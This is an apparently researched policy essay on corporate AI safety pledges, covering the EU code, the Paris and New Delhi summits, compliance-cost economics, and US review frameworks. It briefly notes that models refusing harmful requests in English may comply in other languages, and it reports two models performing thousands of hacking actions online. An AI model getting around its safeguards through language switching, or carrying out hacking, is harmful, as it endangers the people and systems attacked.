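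Kaplan did not give open weights as a reason, but they may have played a part, because a duty to keep a model's risks acceptable is harder to meet once people have downloaded the model. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also publish weights, though, and both signed. Legal strategy or politics could explain the refusal equally well. The US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission in April to criticise the code, and the administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought some US companies were using their refusal as a way to show support for Washington.

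Threatening not to sign probably gave companies more influence over the code than refusing to sign did. The Commission was under pressure to show that its rules were compatible with growth. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that the code had to clarify a law from an earlier political period, when the Commission had since turned to cutting red tape and boosting competitiveness. It would have been embarrassing if the leading developers had ignored the code. One campaigner told the investigators that without their signatures it would be "a joke", so the drafters wanted to give companies enough to make them sign. Google, like Meta, had cast doubt on its participation. Any resulting concessions were available to every signatory, so Meta may have improved the terms for its competitors before declining to sign.

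Few companies are as well placed as Meta to refuse to sign the code. Meta has the lawyers to defend its own way of complying, and it is big enough in the European market that officials will have to engage with it. A startup that refused would have the same duties without a ready-made way to meet them, and its absence would have put no pressure on the drafters.

Meta could refuse to sign the code, but it still had to comply with the Act. The Commission could also remove the choice about the code by formally adopting it for the whole EU. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could do this without the companies' signatures, and could even adopt a stricter version. They add that the code's measures would then become the official way to assess compliance, for Meta as well as for the companies that signed.

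## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: new hosts, new signatories, different promises

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Companies do not seem to have agreed to any new commitments on advanced AI there. At the following summit, which India hosted in New Delhi a year later, at least eleven companies signed a text, but it dealt with usage statistics and languages rather than dangerous models.

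### Paris as a deadline

Singh's review of the summits, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, credits Seoul with voluntary corporate commitments and Paris with a broader agenda of public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. No draft of a French text for companies has become public, nor has any account of officials consulting companies about one.

France may have seen little need for a new text because the Seoul frameworks were only just appearing and the EU's experts were already drafting a code on the same risks, backed by law. France may also have cared more about investment. Nolan (2026) writes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Paris began the summits' shift from governance to commerce.

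The Seoul text did not require the French hosts to collect or assess the frameworks, and it set no consequence for missing the deadline. About ten of the original sixteen companies met it at least in part. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers in Paris stressed the benefits of AI more than its risks, and thought this raised questions about the future of the Seoul goals. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, endorsed the governments' declaration in Paris.

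Later, in November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement. As of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral had still not published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

### The two promises made in New Delhi

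India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. A government page, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, lists them among twelve documents from the summit. The commitments contain two promises. The summary in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) lists four, but only because the transcript breaks up the minister's description of the promise on languages.

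Each company will publish statistics drawn from "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomised usage data", either itself or by contributing to an international project, by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* adds that publication must be consistent with the companies' privacy commitments to users. The stated purpose is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education.

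"Taxonomised" means sorted into categories. For example, a company could take 100,000 chatbot conversations, remove anything that identifies the users, label each conversation by task and publish the finding that 6% were about writing job applications. A labour ministry could then see if that share doubled the next year. But the wording in press reports sets no minimum level of detail, so a company could keep this promise by publishing one worldwide chart that gave the Indian government no information about India.

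Companies will evaluate how well their models work in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They keep "flexibility" over the tools, benchmarks and AI systems they prioritise. They will also work with local organisations to develop and apply tests for under-represented languages.

Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported that the companies would test a subset of under-represented languages. The text that The Indian Express quoted does not limit the subset to under-represented languages, so a company could test Spanish and Japanese itself and leave Santali to its work with local organisations. The quoted passages do not require companies to publish their results, and companies only "aspire" to improve performance. A later Indian government release, NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit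 2026* (2026), said the companies had pledged to develop multilingual and inclusive AI, a stronger commitment than the quoted wording supports.

Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) presented the framework as a move from broad pledges to measurable outcomes. The easiest outcome to measure is whether a company has published any usage statistics by the Swiss summit. According to The Asia Group (2026), companies would report progress through channels such as the G7 code's reporting system. Meta signed in New Delhi but had not filed a report in that system by the end of November 2026.

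### What changed since Seoul

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Assess models and set thresholds | Nothing |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Nothing |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Usage statistics by the Swiss summit |
| Jobs and skills | Nothing | Usage data to inform policy |
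| Languages and cultures | Nothing | Evaluate models in some of them |
| Left to the company | Thresholds and safeguards | Languages, tools, benchmarks and systems |

TIME observed that the New Delhi text did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these subjects out. IndiaAI's list includes a document on AI and child safety, but the company commitments, as reported, do not cover it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more charitable and said it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

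The new subjects filled gaps. Critics had complained in 2023 that the White House commitments included no action on jobs. The New Delhi text includes a promise of data on jobs, but still no action.

Language testing also matters for safety, although the quoted wording concerns performance. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English may agree when asked in another language. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cited the New Delhi commitments as recognising a gap in testing. It warned that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. All six Forum members had signed in New Delhi, so they could use the promise as a reason to test for severe risks in more languages, though the quoted text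 does not oblige them to.

The seven foreign companies named in reports had all signed at Seoul, and the New Delhi text did not cancel those commitments. The four Indian companies had not signed at Seoul. One of them, Sarvam AI, intends to build frontier models that rival the global leaders', according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Sarvam has not promised in either text to withhold a dangerous model.

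### Who signed and who was missing

The 11 reported signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India. The list is probably incomplete, because one account of the summit lists 13 developers. Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage, but only by first name, so it remains unclear how many companies signed.

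Thirteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are not among the reported names, including xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, both Korean companies and all five from China and the Gulf. Some of them still took part in the summit. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in a keynote speech that every organisation needs control over "the turn-on and turn-off button" of the AI it relies on. G42 announced a supercomputer for India with several partners. Nobody has said why these companies did not sign, or whether India asked them to.

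The Chinese companies' absence is commercially odd. DGA Group notes that Chinese laboratories dominate open-weight AI, which many delegates saw as the cheapest way to adapt models to local needs. Poor relations between India and China may have kept the companies away, and the summit also fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. China did endorse the governments' declaration, so it was not boycotting the summit's results altogether.

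Some Indian developers were also missing from the reported signatories. The government had chosen twelve organisations and consortia to build models on Indian data, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). They included Sarvam, Soket and Gnani, which are reported to have signed, and Avataar AI, Shodh AI and Gan AI, which are not.

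### Who drafted the text

Neither the Indian government nor any company has said who wrote either promise. Vaishnaw credited the companies, saying they "have come together to make" the commitments. Nolan wrote that the government announced the commitments and the companies endorsed them. The official accounts of Seoul also left it unclear who wrote the commitments made there.

One or more companies probably saw a draft and asked for changes, because the wording protects them. It gives them "flexibility" over benchmarks and lets them choose which systems to test, and a government that wanted the data would have had little reason to add either term. Indian officials could instead have added them beforehand to avoid an argument with companies they wanted on stage.

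This evidence does not show that any of the eleven named companies helped write the text. The large American developers are the most likely to have done so, because the summit would have seemed less significant without them. The four Indian companies had a different route to the drafters, since the ministry that announced the text also runs the programme that supports Indian model developers. Officials may well have asked for their views, but there is no record of it.

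Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed in Britain to the Dumfries House Principles, a text from December 2026. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse identifies the drafter as the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, and says that negotiations took two months. That little information is enough to clear up who wrote the text, though it doesn't show which company asked for what.

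### Why the subject changed

#### The Indian companies' interests

The promise on languages suits the Indian developers. Sarvam used the summit to launch a model that supports 22 Indian languages, and Gnani launched a speech recognition model. Good tests in Tamil or Marathi would let such companies show customers where foreign models do badly.

But they have been slow to publish results of their own. The comparative assessment found that, by August 2026, Sarvam was the only one of the twelve state-backed developers with published benchmark results across several kinds of task. It found no published results for Soket, and none for Gnani in the fields it surveyed. The companies could have run tests privately, as the promise allows, but companies that had pressed for more testing would probably have published more.

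Their interests explain the promise on usage data even less well, because a small developer has few users to count and the figures might only show how far behind it is.

#### The host's agenda

Both promises fit what the Indian government wanted from the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an event organized around "People, Planet, and Progress", with seven working groups on subjects such as human capital, inclusion and access to AI resources. It says one question at the summit was how rules could serve developing nations instead of being shaped only by the leading developers. Vaishnaw presented the commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance".

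Later texts support this explanation. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all New Delhi signatories, signed the White House accord on safety controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Two months later three New Delhi signatories accepted Macron's text on shutdown mechanisms. The same companies were therefore willing to promise different things to different hosts within a year. There is no sign that India asked for such promises in February, though the companies might have refused them.

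The governments' declaration did not give India everything it wanted. DGA Group found that the declaration omitted the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's speech, and that negotiators had renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". The White House's Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". That position would have made a stricter company text awkward for American signatories, though there is no evidence that Washington intervened in the company text.

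#### Promises close to existing work

The host's agenda explains the choice of subjects better than it explains why the text requires so little. Some of the large developers had already begun the work described in both promises. Anthropic had been publishing its *Economic Index*, which sorts anonymised conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved, since February 2025. OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, that September. The statistics promised in New Delhi are of much the same kind.

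On languages, The Asia Group reports that Anthropic was working with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, on locally relevant evaluations, and that Cohere's research arm released models at the summit that cover more than 70 languages. These companies also had a commercial interest in this work. India was already Anthropic's second-largest market, and a company that sells a chatbot there needs to know whether it works in Hindi.

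This overlap does not prove that Anthropic or OpenAI proposed the promises. An Indian official who wanted to measure AI's effect on jobs could have read the published studies and asked every company for the same, much as British officials could have copied existing safety policies before Seoul. Whoever proposed the promises, India probably chose the subjects, and the large developers' existing work made the promises easy to accept.

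Keeping the promises takes more work for some companies than for others. Anthropic can meet the Swiss deadline with the next edition of a report it already publishes. Soket would have to build a system for sorting conversations, and it would need enough users for the results to be meaningful.

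## Whether the texts suited some business models better than others

Economists have studied why a large company might support a rule that binds it. The company can be better off with the rule than without it if complying costs the company a little and its competitors a lot.

### How a rule can pay for the company it binds

The classic account, *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business, because a competitor with higher costs tends to sell less. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

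Suppose, to use an invented figure, that safety rules cost every AI developer, whatever its size, $5 million a year for testers, security staff and reports.

| | Large developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the rules as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Profit before the rules, at 8% of revenue | $800 million | $4 million |
| Profit after the rules | $795 million | Loss of $1 million |

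If the startup closes and the large developer picks up a quarter of its sales, the large developer gains $12.5 million in revenue. At a 60% margin, it earns $7.5 million from those sales, which is $2.5 million more than the rules cost it.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) gives a general condition for when a stricter regulation raises a dominant company's profit. With the company's output held constant, the condition is ∂p/∂a > ∂AC/∂a, where *a* is the strictness of the regulation, *p* the market price and *AC* the company's average cost. In other words, the price must rise by more than the company's average cost. If a rule adds one cent to the cost of answering a question and lets the company charge two cents more, the company gains a cent on every answer. Such a gain is more likely when the rule makes rivals cut output sharply and when customers will pay more rather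 than go without. It is less likely when rivals can easily expand as the price rises, so competitors that the rule does not cover can make the strategy fail.

A fixed cost such as the $5 million does not make the next answer more expensive, as the one cent does, so it affects prices mainly by driving companies out or discouraging new ones. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs* that the earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, and they examine which levels of fixed cost make the strategy profitable.

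An article in the Cato Institute's regulation review called the theory no more valid than the "widely discarded" stories about predatory pricing. The 1986 paper itself shows that a cost-raising strategy can sometimes lower prices, increase rivals' profits or improve overall welfare.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, published in 2023, the year of the White House commitments, warned that adding to the fixed costs of compliance can entrench monopolies, because large companies can usually afford them more easily. *Certified Safe* (2024), which considers how governments might approve advanced models before release, acknowledged that larger firms could lobby for their own interests against smaller competitors. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), technology companies that call for regulation often help shape it and so "convert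 public fears into private moats".

Open-source advocates and Meta make a related argument about concentration. Hugging Face, Mozilla and Meta were among the first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition". Four days after the letter was published, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Neither argument depends on compliance costs, because a restriction on publishing weights would put even a well-funded open-weight developer out of that business.

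Some of this criticism also serves the critics' commercial interests, though that does not make it wrong. Meta publishes its models' weights, so it benefits if officials see rules on open models as favoring OpenAI. The other side of the argument has a commercial interest too.

### What four kinds of clause cost each business

The table compares four duties that a safety text might include. The entries are inferences from how each business works, since no public study has measured what these duties cost each type of company.

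| Business model | Guarding weights | Withdrawing a released model | Monitoring users | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Costly, but in its own interest | Easy to do, with lost sales | Fairly cheap | Costly, and may delay a launch |
| Open-weight developer | Costly before release, irrelevant after | Impossible for downloaded copies | Impossible for downloaded copies | Costly, and harder because users can alter the model |
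| Cloud or chip supplier | Cheap for a cloud, little to guard for a chip designer | A cloud can stop hosting it; a chip designer can do little | Possible for a cloud, very hard for a chip designer | Little, unless it trains models |
| Business-software vendor | Little to guard | Must find a replacement model | Possible, within customers' contracts | Depends on information from its supplier |
| Startup | Heavy for its size | May lose its only product | Heavy for its size | Heaviest for its size |

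**Closed-model developers** have the easiest time with these duties. Every request passes through computers they control, so they can look for misuse, block an account or switch off a model that proves dangerous. They would guard their weights even without a rule, because they sell access to them. Testing is the exception, because a bad result can delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead, and developers lose more from the delay when the product is more valuable.

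Open-weight developers cannot keep two of the four promises. The open-weights letter, which defends these companies, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". These developers can test their models, but the testing is harder. A closed-model developer can test its model together with the filters that customers will encounter, whereas an open-weight developer has to work out what the model will do after someone has removed the filters and trained it further.

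Cloud and chip suppliers gain from most outcomes. A cloud company can sell secure storage and testing capacity to developers that need them. Nvidia profits from demand for chips whether models are open or closed, though a rule that led to fewer developers would probably reduce its sales.

Business-software vendors care most about which company in the supply chain has to do the compliance work. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* says that Google, Microsoft and others asked the EU to regulate downstream providers rather than the developers of general-purpose models. If those companies had succeeded, a vendor that adapts someone else's model would have been responsible for training it could not inspect. This would have raised costs for customers as much as for rivals.

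**Startups** use one of the other business models on a small budget, and their position depends greatly on whether duties differ between countries. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) describes a "compliance trap" for AI startups caused by the lack of standardised rules, and argues that a single global standard would at least let them budget for compliance. On this view, a common code can help small companies by sparing them the cost of separate legal advice for every market.

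Closed-model developers would mostly have followed the White House text's clauses on weights and testing anyway. None of the text's eight promises is to recall a model or monitor its users, which open-weight developers cannot do, and its weights clause applies only until release. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a risk threshold is harder on open-weight developers, though they choose the threshold themselves.

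Companies that wanted to use the White House text against open-weight rivals therefore either left out or failed to get the clauses that would have hurt those rivals most. The texts suited closed-model developers better, but mainly because those developers had less to change.

### Reasons to doubt that rivals paid much

Salop and Scheffman's example was a mandatory standard, but the AI commitments were voluntary. A company could decline to sign them, or sign and do very little. Many signatories did only part of what they had promised, and none faced a penalty. The startup in the illustration would not pay $5 million a year to keep a promise that nobody enforced. It could face that cost later if legislators copied the promises into law, as California and New York have done with safety frameworks, but both laws apply to frontier developers.

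Most of the texts also exempted small companies, because their thresholds were at or near the frontier. The White House's September edits are the main exception, although companies behind the frontier could still decline to sign. Scope limits help a startup less if it is about to catch up, because it would go from having no duties to having all of them with its first model good enough to win customers from the incumbents.

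The texts had a safety reason to focus on frontier models, because officials feared the most capable models most, and the incumbents had built them. Events in 2026 have supported that fear. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Hugging Face reported that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days that July. The focus on frontier models is poor evidence of whether officials wrote a text purely for safety or incumbents wrote it to suit themselves, because both could have chosen that focus.

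The incumbents' conduct on binding rules is better evidence of whether they wanted to raise rivals' costs. If they did, they should have welcomed laws that competitors could not ignore. But when California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill with documentation and review duties for the largest developers, much of the industry fought it. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. It says Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support. This looks more like companies trying to keep their own costs down. However, the bill is an imperfect test of the theory, because it covered only the largest companies and would have put little burden on small rivals.

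Governments also had aims of their own. India wanted data on jobs and wanted AI tested in more languages, the G7 added copyright, and American officials worried about theft of model weights. Only some of these aims suited the incumbents.

On the evidence up to 2025, the texts probably gave the incumbents a small advantage in compliance and a larger one in reputation. There is little sign that the texts raised any rival's costs enough to change the market. The argument that they favoured incumbents is stronger where a promise leads to a binding rule, or where customers and officials start to treat a voluntary review as a mark of approval. Both became real possibilities in the summer of 2026.

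### Hassabis's standards body

At a G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed a standards framework in which governments would share some oversight with companies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Authorship is much easier to trace when a company's leader signs the proposal, as Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, did when he published his own plan on 14 July.

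Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under federal oversight. It would work in stages:

1. The body chooses benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model for testing up to 30 days before release.
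3. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, while weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Industry would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

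The exemption answers much of the complaint about small companies. A compulsory test would affect open and closed models unequally, even though their treatment looks equal. If a closed model helps a tester to design a pathogen, its developer can add a stronger filter and try again. An open-weight developer needs a safeguard that still works after the model is downloaded, and may have to abandon the release. That would be a serious commercial handicap, but it could also be the right result if the open model is more dangerous.

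Hassabis proposed developing the tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" until the body could write its own. A startup that reached the threshold in the second year would therefore face tests that its competitors had helped design, and its open-source allies would have only some of the seats on the board.

Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Their support would be expected if the idea gives incumbents an advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it harder.

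Critics of FINRA raise a different danger, which is leniency towards incumbents. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that pay for it, and Kahn cites a litigation consultancy's analysis, which found that FINRA applied its new "restricted" label to no firm in the first year, though at least 13 deserved it. A body like that could also be too hard on the incumbents' rivals, but evidence of leniency does not establish this.

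The incumbents wanted different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the start, while Altman preferred an international forum under US leadership. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the EU code, criticised the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan and asked for a clear route to compulsory rules, with independent audits.

### The letter for open weights

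The open-weights letter came out ten days after Hassabis's proposal, while officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it and rallied other companies to sign, but Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. Neither account establishes who wrote the text.

The open-weights letter had 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested that a company's business model helps predict its position, because chip suppliers want as many models as possible and closed-model developers want to protect the price of access.

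That rule fit the first list well, but it fit less well after Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all except Anthropic.

The late signatures might be sincere, because Google and OpenAI also publish some model weights. They might also mean little, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. The letter defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique, while allowing for legal action against unlawful copying. OpenAI signed even though this passage helps startups and open-weight developers catch up at the expense of companies like it.

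Amodei replied three days after the letter came out. In Anthropic's statement, he said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that protecting US companies from competition "has never been my goal". He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in some uses. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, giving the example of a virus that someone could make quickly but that would take years to defend against. He proposed compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

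Anthropic's position is consistent with both its commercial interest and its long-standing view of the risks, and the same is true of Nvidia's. An outsider can therefore use a company's business model to predict its position, but not to judge whether its argument is correct.

### Who shaped the US review framework

The Trump administration was meanwhile preparing its own voluntary system for reviewing models before release. In May 2026 it shared a draft executive order with unnamed private-sector representatives. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft asked companies to provide certain models at least 90 days before release, and OpenAI reportedly supported it. President Trump cancelled the signing. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites press reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had warned him that reviews could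 slow AI development. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta denied this and said that Musk and Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only after he dropped the order.

Trump signed a new order in early June with a review period of "up to 30 days". The change in wording is consistent with the reported objections, but two of the three people named dispute those reports, and no official has confirmed why the period changed.

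The order required officials to write a detailed framework by 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably had the best chance to influence it, since they had reportedly received a draft and jointly submitted edits. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the companies commented on an early draft and officials then finished the framework without showing it to them again.

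Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the briefing included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. She described the text as a current draft, but a White House official told Semafor that the work was already complete. If the official was right, the companies that first saw the text that day did not help write it. They may still affect how the framework works, because the White House said it was working with industry to put it into practice, as CNN's Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

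### What the exemption for open models implies

The framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, and is likely to exclude companies with less advanced systems too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) connects the exemption with price, but price is not one of the reported conditions.

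A strategy of raising rivals' costs would need the opposite arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face the delay of up to 30 days, detailed access logs and limits on their own employees' use of the model. Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot could publish an equally capable model without any review. In the earlier illustration, the large closed-model developer would now pay the $5 million and its open-weight rivals would pay nothing. Those rivals could expand if it raised its prices, which is one of the conditions under which the strategy fails.

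The exemption for open-weight models also conflicts with what two of the three companies reported to have edited the draft had asked for in public. Hassabis and Amodei both wanted testing to cover capable open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called the exemption a setback for Amodei. Either the companies did not press the point in private, or officials rejected it.

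The exemption suited Nvidia and Meta much better. Mitchell reported that Huang had met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, but nobody has reported that he asked for the exemption. The administration also had its own reasons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said it wanted to support American open-source AI, and Trump had said he did not want restrictions that would put the country second to China. If a company did obtain the exemption, it benefited chip suppliers and open-weight developers, some of them incumbents as large as the companies that lost.

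The framework could still favour closed-model developers by increasing demand for their models. Nolan reported that open-weight companies worried customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. A bank, for example, might pay extra for a reviewed model over an unreviewed one, in which case the review would be a net benefit to its developer. There is no public evidence yet that customers behave this way. Closed-model developers also had a more immediate reason to take part. In June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, so a predictable 30-day review may have seemed a small burden by comparison.

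The other advantage is knowing what the framework says. The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. But the exemption makes the text less important to them than to a closed-model startup approaching the frontier, which could fall under the definition without knowing how officials interpret it. OpenAI has been briefed on the rules and can plan a launch around them, while the startup has to guess or decline a review that its larger competitors can advertise.

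The exemption may not last, because officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A voluntary review would require some time and staff from Meta or Nvidia. If passing the review later became compulsory, as Hassabis proposed for his own system, the companies would have to show that a model was safe when used by people who could alter it.
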